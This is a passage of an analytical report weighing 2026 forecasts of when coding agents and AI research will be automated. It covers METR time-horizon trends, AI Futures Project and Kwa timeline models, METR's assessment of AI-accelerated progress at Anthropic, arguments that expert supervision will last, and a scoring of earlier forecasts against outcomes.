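They gave three reasons for the shorter doubling times. METR's revised task suite showed a faster trend than the old one, new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had stayed on that trend, and their own further analysis of the existing data also supported shorter doubling times. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one year, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That cut is mostly his own judgement of one model, whereas the shorter doubling times are based on published measurements.

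The two forecasters also cited the commercial growth of coding agents. Claude Code's annualized revenue had passed $2.5 billion in early February, nine months after its release. They gave a little weight to staff at AI companies who kept predicting even earlier dates. They reasoned that if nobody at these companies had thought automation by 2029 was possible, that would have been a good reason to doubt it.

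### The milestone calculation

This illustrative calculation is much simpler than the project's model. Suppose the best coding agent has an 80% horizon of 5 hours, and an automated coder needs one of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. The 5-hour figure is about what a 50% horizon of 27 hours would imply if the old ratio between the two still held. The horizon would have to grow 400-fold, which is about 8.6 doublings (log₂ 400). At four months per doubling, that would take about 35 months.

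If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the first takes 4 months, the second 3.6, the third 3.24, and so on. Write D for the length of the first doubling, r for the ratio of each doubling's length to the one before, and n for the number of doublings. The total is

D × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r) = 4 × (1 − 0.9^8.64) / 0.1 ≈ 24 months

Changing one input at a time gives these totals, in months:

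| Change to the example | Each doubling 10% shorter | All doublings equal | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 35 | 51 |
| Start from 2.5 hours | 26 | 39 | 60 |
| Require 6,000 hours (three years) | 26 | 41 | 66 |
| First doubling takes 5.5 months | 33 | 48 | 70 |

The date depends most on whether doublings get shorter or longer. That assumption moves the date by more than two years in the first row, while tripling the required horizon moves it by about six months if doublings stay equal and by less than three months if they shrink. With shrinking doublings, the total time can never exceed 40 months, however long the required horizon is. Two forecasters who both assumed shrinking doublings could therefore predict nearly the same date even if one thought the job required a one-year horizon and the other a hundred-year one.

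The full model has the same weakness. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa reports that changing only the parameter for how much harder or easier each successive doubling becomes could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Forecasters have to set this parameter largely by judgement, because several growth curves fit past data about equally well.

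The starting horizon also depends on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check at around 20 times METR's figure; its author had expected about four times. The author raised the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. But for randomly chosen tasks from inside AI companies, the same post puts the horizon at a half to a third of METR's. At four months per doubling, starting from the easy-to-check tasks would bring the milestone forward by about 17 months, and starting from the companies' own tasks would delay it by four to six.

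### Counting speed-ups instead of hours

By August, the project had come to regard the time horizon as a poor basis for forecasts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They preferred to forecast coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

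Kokotajlo estimated that present uplift is 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder would provide an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

The present uplift is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, while the average answer in an Anthropic staff survey in April was 4. If his other two numbers stayed the same, a present uplift of 1.2 would put the forecast at May 2029, and an uplift of 4 would put it at September 2027.

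The doubling time comes partly from the same surveys. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 rose twelvefold and doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. They expect employees to overestimate their own uplift, but note that this would distort the growth rate only if the overestimate were growing.

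That defence works if the bias is constant, but enthusiasm for coding agents may well have grown over those seven months. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence about overall risk. It objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing, and noted that in its own research it had struggled to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

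A third method extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company to a level that the forecasters guessed an automated coder would bring in. All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would mean more if different people had chosen the inputs for each method. Their final forecasts still varied a great deal:

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
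|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates apply only if companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or the companies themselves slow development, a late arrival wouldn't show that the forecasts were wrong.

### A simpler model points to 2032

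Kwa's model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and doesn't use time horizons. It forecasts f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

f = 1 / (1 + exp(−v(ln E − ln E₅₀)))

E is effective compute, E₅₀ is the amount at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute. In the model, people do the remaining tasks and are the bottleneck. If AI does half the tasks almost instantly, people can spend twice as much time on the other half, so research labour speeds up by a factor of two. In general the factor is 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of tasks AI does, so it reaches 100 when AI does 99% of them. Kwa guessed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which gives a speed-up of 1.33 to 2.

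According to the formula, going from 50% to 99% automation takes about a thousandfold increase in effective compute at one end of his range for v and a 240-million-fold increase at the other. He assumes that software efficiency was improving fivefold a year and that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, which together make effective compute grow 13-fold a year. If that pace continued, the increase would take 2.7 years in the first case and 7.5 in the second. In his simulations, automation also speeds up research, further software gains become harder to find, and computing power grows more slowly after 2029. The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032.

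That is four years after Kokotajlo's spring date, but the two forecasts aren't directly comparable because Kwa doesn't separate coding from the rest of AI research. His 99% includes deciding which experiments to run. He also made deliberately cautious assumptions. In his model, AI never quite automates all the work, and its abilities can't grow faster than exponentially unless its inputs do. Even so, he concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

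"Any reasonable model" is a strong claim to rest on about 15 hours of work and parameters that Kwa calls educated guesses. He would have liked to backtest the model by fitting it to old data and comparing its predictions with what came later, but he thought this probably wasn't feasible because AI automated so little research before 2025.

### Inside Anthropic

The best evidence of feedback comes from METR staff who worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

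Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

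According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain why progress had sped up. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

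Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it did so to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Cotra points out that the redacted material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with the doubling. METR's judgement deserves considerable weight, because it took no payment for the work and saw far more than any other outside group has published on. But the public evidence for a doubling is an index with a wide range of possible readings, and readers largely have to trust METR that AI caused it.

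Anthropic had been more cautious in public than in private. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the overall factor was higher. METR calculated from figures in that version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

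The factor of two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects a doubling that AI could plausibly have caused. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

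### What doubled progress implies about researchers

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes partly from better software and partly from more training compute, and AI has mainly accelerated software. If each normally contributes half, software progress has to triple to double the total. Cotra allows for software progress speeding up by a factor of two to three.

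Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Suppose labour and computing power matter equally, so that the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. Making discoveries two to three times as fast on the same computers then takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates a labour speed-up of roughly 10, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

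The match is less reassuring than it looks, because it depends on labour and computing power mattering equally. Cotra's model gives labour a weight of 0.5, but Kwa's gives it at most 0.35. A weight of 0.35 changes the earlier result of 4 to 9 into 7 to 23, and a weight of 0.25 changes it into 16 to 81. Under Kwa's formula, a tenfold speed-up would also mean that AI was already doing 90% of research tasks, less than a year after he had guessed 25% to 50%. Either automation moved extraordinarily fast in 2026 or some step in this reasoning is wrong.

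Kwa has also tried to infer the researchers' speed-up from how much code Anthropic reports producing, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion. The inference is difficult because code is only part of research. If a researcher spends half their time on other work that AI can't shorten, even instant coding can only double the research they finish. One commenter on Kwa's post wrote that a product team could test more ideas once code became easier to produce, but found good ones about as often as before.

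### Google's two accounts

In October 2026, however, the news site Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The lab's internal index of capability had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its new model, described in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), had scored above the trend, but the lab credited that to more computing power and organizational investment.

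On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

Both accounts could be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a lab needs more and more research labour to keep its old pace, and AI could supply much of that labour without the index rising any faster. Something may also have changed between October and late November. But the October account was based on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu gave no number, so his remark is weak evidence that Google has seen anything like Anthropic's doubling. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers together also suggests that Anthropic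 may be unusual.

### The November forecasts

The AI Futures Project weighted METR's findings heavily. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

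All the forecasters now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define it roughly as AI that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than the world's best human researchers without AI. In their model, AI automates coding before it automates research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, so a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 implies an automated coder by then.

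They reached that date by several routes:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff-reported labour uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing uplift from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
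| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Several of these methods use data from Anthropic, so they are not fully independent evidence. The last one also relies on runs to which the model had given a very low probability, and Lifland and colleagues could not work out why it had been so wrong. When they also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions.

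The horizon trend alone would not produce an automated coder by the end of 2027. For an 80% horizon to grow from 5 hours to 2,000 (about a working year) by then, it would have to double about every seven weeks, more than twice as fast as METR measured in November. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, it would reach only about 65 hours. A forecaster who expects an automated coder in 2027 must therefore expect much sharper acceleration within months, or believe that automating coding requires a horizon of weeks rather than a year.

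## The case that expert supervision will last

People who expect expert supervision to last rarely deny that coding agents are improving quickly. Arvind Narayanan, who leads a Princeton team that works on how to evaluate AI agents, compares AI's importance to that of the industrial revolution in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) and rejects the label of skeptic. He and others doubt that better test results mean software work can be done without experts. They have four main reasons, each of which can be accepted without the others: the tests use unusually tidy tasks, small errors add up over a long job, the steps that still need humans limit how fast the work gets done, and the scales on which progress looks exponential may have no fixed meaning.

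### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* starts from five differences that METR itself listed between its original tasks and real work. The tasks were scored automatically, and none involved working with or against other agents. Few required careful use of a limited resource, very few penalized a single mistake, and the environment usually stayed the same unless the agent changed it. At the invoice firm, by contrast, a colleague may be editing the same file, and a wrong date range may reach customers before anyone notices.

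METR broke these differences down into 16 factors and gave a "messiness" score to each task that takes a person at least a minute. On the messier half of those tasks, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been METR's headline result. But the models in that comparison date from early 2025 or before, so the 30% figure is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

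Witkin also suspects that some models had seen the answers. He identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families behind METR's original chart. Of these, eleven had public solutions and another ten had public tasks. The mix of tasks may also have made the models look more capable than they were. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 of the chart's tasks were between 1.5 and 3.5 hours long, the range that contained GPT-5's first estimated horizon. Most HCAST tasks of that length are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering, and OpenAI has said that it trained its Codex models for both.

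The usual reply is that all this affects the level of the trend but not its slope. One reader pointed Witkin to METR's follow-up work on other kinds of task, which also seemed to show exponential growth. If the slopes match, even a large gap between tidy and ordinary work would only delay progress on ordinary work. For example, the 40- to 100-fold gap between software tasks and operating a computer by looking at the screen is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or 19 to 24 months at METR's November pace.

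Witkin answers that the slope may be wrong too, because specialists, whom METR mostly didn't test, might save much more time on long tasks than on short ones, which would make the true trend flatter. That is plausible, but some of Witkin's other evidence points the opposite way. METR watched 50 recordings of its testers and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent 25–75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This inflates the measured times for short tasks, so the true trend would be steeper.

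The reply also fails if the gap is widening. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that it is widening.

METR partly addressed the selection argument in its November update by adding tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reported that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often writes with Narayanan, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He also said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. In the reported comments, he did not give a date when supervision might end.

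Newer models are getting better at designing evaluations. METR rated the work of recent ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, though the bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR's staff. Two verbal grades aren't enough to measure a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. The selection argument's account of how good agents are at judgement tasks today is therefore well supported, but neither side has a reliable estimate of how fast they are improving.

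### When small errors multiply

Suppose a job has n steps, each step goes right with probability p, and one failure ruins the job. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing correctly is pⁿ. For 20 steps:

- at 95% per step, 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%
- at 99% per step, 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time looks dependable to someone watching a single step, but it fails almost two-thirds of 20-step jobs. Even at 99% per step, it completes only about 13% of 200-step jobs. On this view, people will have to check long jobs at several points until agents become far more reliable at each step.

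The sum changes if the agent can notice and repair its own errors. If it fixes a share c of them, the chance that a step ends up right rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − c). With an initial success rate of 95% per step, this gives:

| Share of errors the agent repairs | Success over 20 steps | Success over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | under 0.01% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 82% | 13% |
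| 90% | 90% | 37% |

Repairing four errors in five has the same effect as raising the first-time success rate from 95% to 99%. But the agent would have to repair about 95% of its errors to finish 95% of the 20-step jobs, and an even larger share to finish longer jobs at the same rate.

An agent can repair an error only if something reveals it and the damage is reversible. An error that makes a test fail usually meets both conditions. Nothing reveals an error that no test covers, such as the invoice bug, and fixing the code later can't recall invoices customers have already received. Agents could usually recover from a single mistake on METR's original tasks, but some real jobs don't allow that.

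People who expect early automation can use the same formula to support their view. When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps an agent can complete at a given success rate. If developers kept halving the error rate at regular intervals, the length of the jobs an agent could finish would grow exponentially.

Results on METR's tasks also fit the simple formula poorly. If GPT-5 had a constant chance of failing in each minute of human task time, and a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, it would succeed on about 88% of 25-minute tasks and 9% of eight-hour ones. METR's fitted curve gave 80% and 27%, so GPT-5 did worse on the short tasks than it would have with a constant failure rate, and better on the long ones.

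One would expect that pattern if some jobs suit the model and others don't. An agent that gets 99% of steps right on half of its jobs and 91% on the other half averages 95% per step, but it would finish 48% of 20-step jobs, compared with 36% if it were 95% accurate on every job. A supervisor who checked every step equally would waste time on the easy half, so it would be more useful to know in advance which half a job belongs to.

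### The slow steps that remain

The bottleneck argument is compatible with agents becoming excellent at coding. Suppose a new feature takes the invoice firm ten working days: two to decide what it should do, four to write and test it, two to review it, and two to try it with customers. An agent that did the writing and testing instantly would cut the total to six days, making the firm about 1.7 times as fast. A still better coding agent would save no more time. Google's October figure, that 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, is consistent with this argument.

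Narayanan makes a broader version of the argument. He draws on studies of how technologies such as electricity spread through the economy, and looks for factors besides capability that determine whether anyone can use an agent in practice. He concludes that no milestone in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work, and he advises building skills that complement AI, including taste and judgement. He makes an exception for an abrupt future change such as recursive self-improvement, which he takes seriously but is "not particularly losing sleep over".

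However, bottlenecks can disappear, and the gains then come late and all at once. If agents also did the review and the customer trials instantly, the firm's feature would take two days, a fivefold speed-up. If they then cut the time spent deciding from two days to half a day, the speed-up would be twentyfold. A firm that is only 1.7 times as fast today may be far from full automation or fairly close to it, depending on how hard the remaining steps are to automate.

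In AI research, proponents of early automation can point to METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns there either. But METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An AI lab is also an unusual workplace, since the people who ask for a research tool will often use it themselves. At a bank or a hospital, other people have to approve the software and adapt to it.

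Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, sees a possible bottleneck inside AI research too. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), he and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which better AI speeds up its own development by making ever more efficient use of a fixed supply of computing power and roughly fixed real-world data. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence that this loop would run through many orders of magnitude before it stalled. He gave it a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

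Kokotajlo replied that once AI fully automates AI research, current limitations, such as models needing large amounts of data to learn, will fade fairly quickly.

### Whether "exponential" describes the ability or the scale

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a different objection to the charts. He argues that to say progress is speeding up or slowing down, one needs an interval scale, on which each extra unit always represents the same amount of improvement. Temperature in degrees Celsius works this way, but scores on a maths test don't. Someone who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but nobody would call them 50% better.

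Lewis finds that, on METR's suite, each additional six percentage points in the share of tasks solved corresponds to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so a model that goes from 50% to 62% has roughly quadrupled its horizon. Plotted as scores, the results follow a fairly straight line up to about 2024 and a steeper one since, whereas the same results in hours curve sharply upwards.

Treating time horizons as a direct measure of capability also leads to odd conclusions. The 50% horizon rose by 426 minutes, from 293 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. By this measure, a single version update was a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. Lewis admits that this comparison may be unfair, because Opus 4.6 was above the trend and its estimate was very uncertain. At 80% success, the same update added only 40% as much as all earlier progress.

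His explanation is that the time a person needs for a task rises exponentially as the task gets harder relative to their ability. A child may take a few minutes to do a multiplication that an adult knows by heart, and the adult might need weeks for a problem that a doctoral student solves in an afternoon. If this is right, a model that improved by equal steps in difficulty would have an exponentially growing horizon.

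Lewis suspects that the 2024 speed-up is partly an artefact too. METR's suite combines a set of very short, single-step tasks with the longer HCAST tasks. Because a long task has many steps, a small difference in reliability per step produces a large difference in results. Scores would therefore rise faster once models reached the HCAST tasks, even if the models improved steadily. METR's data does bend at about that point. The Epoch Capabilities Index also gained many new reasoning benchmarks just as reasoning models appeared. If Lewis is right, the index's agreement with METR's data is weaker confirmation of the speed-up than it seems, though he calls his evidence on the index far from conclusive.

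Horizon estimates for the newest models also depend increasingly on how analysts process the data. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularization, a statistical technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older models, so it changed the slope of the trend as well as its level.

People can still forecast particular events without deciding whether an agent that can do 100-hour tasks is "twice as capable" as one that can do 50-hour tasks. For example, whether agents will complete half of some set of 100-hour tasks by a given date has a yes-or-no answer. Lewis himself accepts that doing tasks twice as long isn't a crazy stand-in for being twice as productive, since employers pay for labour by the hour. He thinks the least bad option is to use economic measures, such as the company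 revenue that the AI Futures Project extrapolated.

Lewis's argument weakens the case that coding will be fully automated soon, but it doesn't make a late date more likely. Progress that follows a straight line on his preferred scale could still reach full automation next year, because nobody knows where on that scale full automation lies.

### Later dates, and a change of sides

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, according to Patel. Full automation covers much more than programming, so coding agents could need little supervision well before then. The forecast doesn't depend on slow near-term progress, since Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

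Erdil's forecast seems to have moved earlier. In April 2025, Patel interviewed Erdil and a colleague, and titled the interview's opening chapter "AGI will take another 3 decades". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. If the two forecasts are comparable, Erdil's estimate shrank by about 15 years in 19 months.

Patel went further and reversed his view. In his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Dwarkesh Podcast archive), he called continual learning a huge bottleneck. Continual learning is the ability to keep improving from experience on the job, as a new employee does. Even in early 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. That November, Patel (2026) predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best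 human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Progress in mathematics did much to persuade Patel. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, but by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI got this far without doing either, and that AI research needs them less because mathematicians want new concepts, while AI companies mainly want methods that measurably improve their models. He also cites Anthropic's figure that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

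Patel still accepts much of the selection argument. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that models are worse than people at almost everything, and that well-scoped coding is a small part of an industry that makes up 1% of the economy. He notes that a model can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't work as his video editor. He expects progress to spread because AI research has good automatic measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Better AI researchers would then build models that are also good at work no program can score.

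Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, argues that choosing a measure that models can't game is most of the work. Patel replies that a real advance shows up on many different measures at once. METR's judgement tasks give Wu's objection some support, because designing an evaluation means deciding what to measure, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

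## How past predictions compared with what happened

Several forecasts about coding agents made in 2025 and early 2026 have now reached, or nearly reached, their target dates. Some forecasts of time horizons were too high and others too low. Forecasters overestimated SWE-bench scores and greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. AI companies' predictions about themselves are harder to score, mostly because of their wording.

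### Three ways to score a forecast

For a quantity that grows by doubling, such as the time horizon, a useful measure of error is the outcome divided by the forecast. A forecast of 20 hours with an outcome of 40 gives a ratio of 2, and a forecast of 40 with an outcome of 20 gives 0.5, so both are off by one doubling. The ratio can also be converted into time. If the trend doubles every seven months, an outcome of twice the forecast came seven months earlier than expected.

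Some forecasters give a range, such as their 20th to 80th percentiles, which should contain the outcome about 60% of the time. A single miss proves little. A forecaster can also avoid misses by giving a uselessly wide range, so the width matters as well as the hit rate.

For yes-or-no questions there is the Brier score, where lower is better. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest ran a survey of forecasts for 2025, and Epoch AI later compared the answers with what happened. Three of the questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own official risk ratings for its models:

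| Risk area | Median forecast that OpenAI would raise the rating | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model autonomy | 65% | Yes | (0.65 − 1)² = 0.12 |
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Yes | (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 30% | Yes | (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 |

The average Brier score across the three resolved questions is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. One bad miss raised the average, as the other two questions average 0.14. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, especially when one company decided all three outcomes. A fourth question, about persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework in April 2025.

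### A backtest of the horizon trend

*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether companies will build software instead of buying it, backtests the trend in METR's time horizons. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of the 50% horizon, using only frontier models released in 2023 and 2024. It then extends the line past February 2025, when Anthropic previewed Claude Code, and compares it with the horizons of eight later frontier models.

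All eight models had longer horizons than the line predicted. The median ratio of actual to predicted horizon was 3.6, or 1.85 doublings (log₂ 3.6). Assuming a seven-month doubling time, a model at that ratio arrived about 13 months earlier than forecast.

The eight misses out of eight are closer to one error than to eight, because once the trend steepened, nearly every new record was bound to lie above the old line. Malo and colleagues also used the task suite that METR released in January 2026, which nobody had in December 2024. They warn that the selection of models and changes in the mix of tasks may have affected the result, and that the result doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating.

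They also projected forward, and METR's November figure allows an early check. Their line for models since 2023, which doubles every 129 days, reaches a 40-hour working week in December 2026. Their line for models since 2019 reaches it in November 2027. For November 2026, the lines give roughly 34 hours and 10 hours, respectively. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours, so the faster line was somewhat too high and the slower one was too low by a factor of about 2.7. The comparison is rough because the tasks are new, but the faster line would still be closer unless those tasks inflated the horizon by almost half.

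*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes the same result more loosely, reporting that METR found models finishing tasks that take people about a full working week. Someone relying on that article would judge the 40-hour forecast correct a month early, even though the 27-hour figure falls short of it.

### Cotra's January forecast and her March revision

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, including one for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have reported by 31 December. The record was then about five hours, set by Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours because the trend might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours. Her 80th percentile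 was a true horizon of probably around 40 hours, which she expected to be too long for METR to measure accurately.

Seven weeks later, Cotra called these forecasts "much too conservative". By February, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Though very uncertain, this was already half her year-end median, so she no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks in December. She also noted that agents had done better than most people expected, though imperfectly, on projects that would take people weeks or months, such as writing a web browser or a C compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run). Her new guess was over 100 hours for the kinds of task in METR's suite, if METR could measure times that long.

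That was a large revision to make after one model. *AGI Progress Journal (2026)* recorded that METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 had been 14.5 hours. On the same day, METR estimated 6.5 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out on the same date as Opus 4.6 and did no better than OpenAI's previous model. Two weeks after Cotra's post, METR said that noise in the human task times might be inflating the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Using one approach, it estimated that correcting for this noise would lower them by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. A 30% cut would bring Opus 4.6 down to about 8 hours.

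The January forecast looks very good against METR's November figure of 27 hours, which was 1.1 times the forecast's median and well inside its range of 15 to 40 hours. The March revision looks poor, because its guess was at least 3.7 times the November figure.

The change of task suite weakens both verdicts, but it weakens the one on Cotra's March guess more. Her January forecast was about the figure METR would report, and she noted then that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately. That figure is on course to fall within her range, although METR could still report a longer horizon before the end of December. Her March guess was about the horizon agents would have on tasks like the old ones, and METR has never measured a horizon that long on such tasks.

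These verdicts would be reversed if the new tasks shifted the estimate far enough. If they lowered it by more than a third, the equivalent figure on the old tasks would be above 40 hours, outside Cotra's January range. If they raised it by more than 80%, the equivalent would be below 15 hours. Shifts of that size are possible. METR's smaller revision in January raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, and ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the March guess could be right only if the new tasks lowered the horizon by a factor of at least 3.7. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots alongside horizons whenever a suite gains longer tasks, which would help show whether length still tracks difficulty among those tasks.

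Another of Cotra's January forecasts is not affected by the new METR tasks. She predicted that the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of 2026, and it had reached 174 by November. The extra five points amount to about four months of progress at the rate she was extrapolating, 15.5 points a year. Her January forecasts were therefore a little low on general capability, which makes "much too conservative" look like an overcorrection.

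She also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development during 2026. Other forecasters told her this seemed high, but in the March post on Planned Obsolescence she said it felt about right again because she saw no solid trend that ruled out full automation. If it hasn't happened by 31 December, her forecast will get a Brier score of 0.01. That is a good score, but one unlikely event gives little evidence about whether 10% was a better forecast than 2% or 20%.

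### AI 2027, by its authors' own grading

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, AI fully automates coding in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a self-assessment of the first nine months of predictions, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

| Quantity | Prediction | Outcome |
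|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| 80% time horizon | An accelerating curve | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| AI's speed-up of software research | Rising during 2025 | Behind pace |

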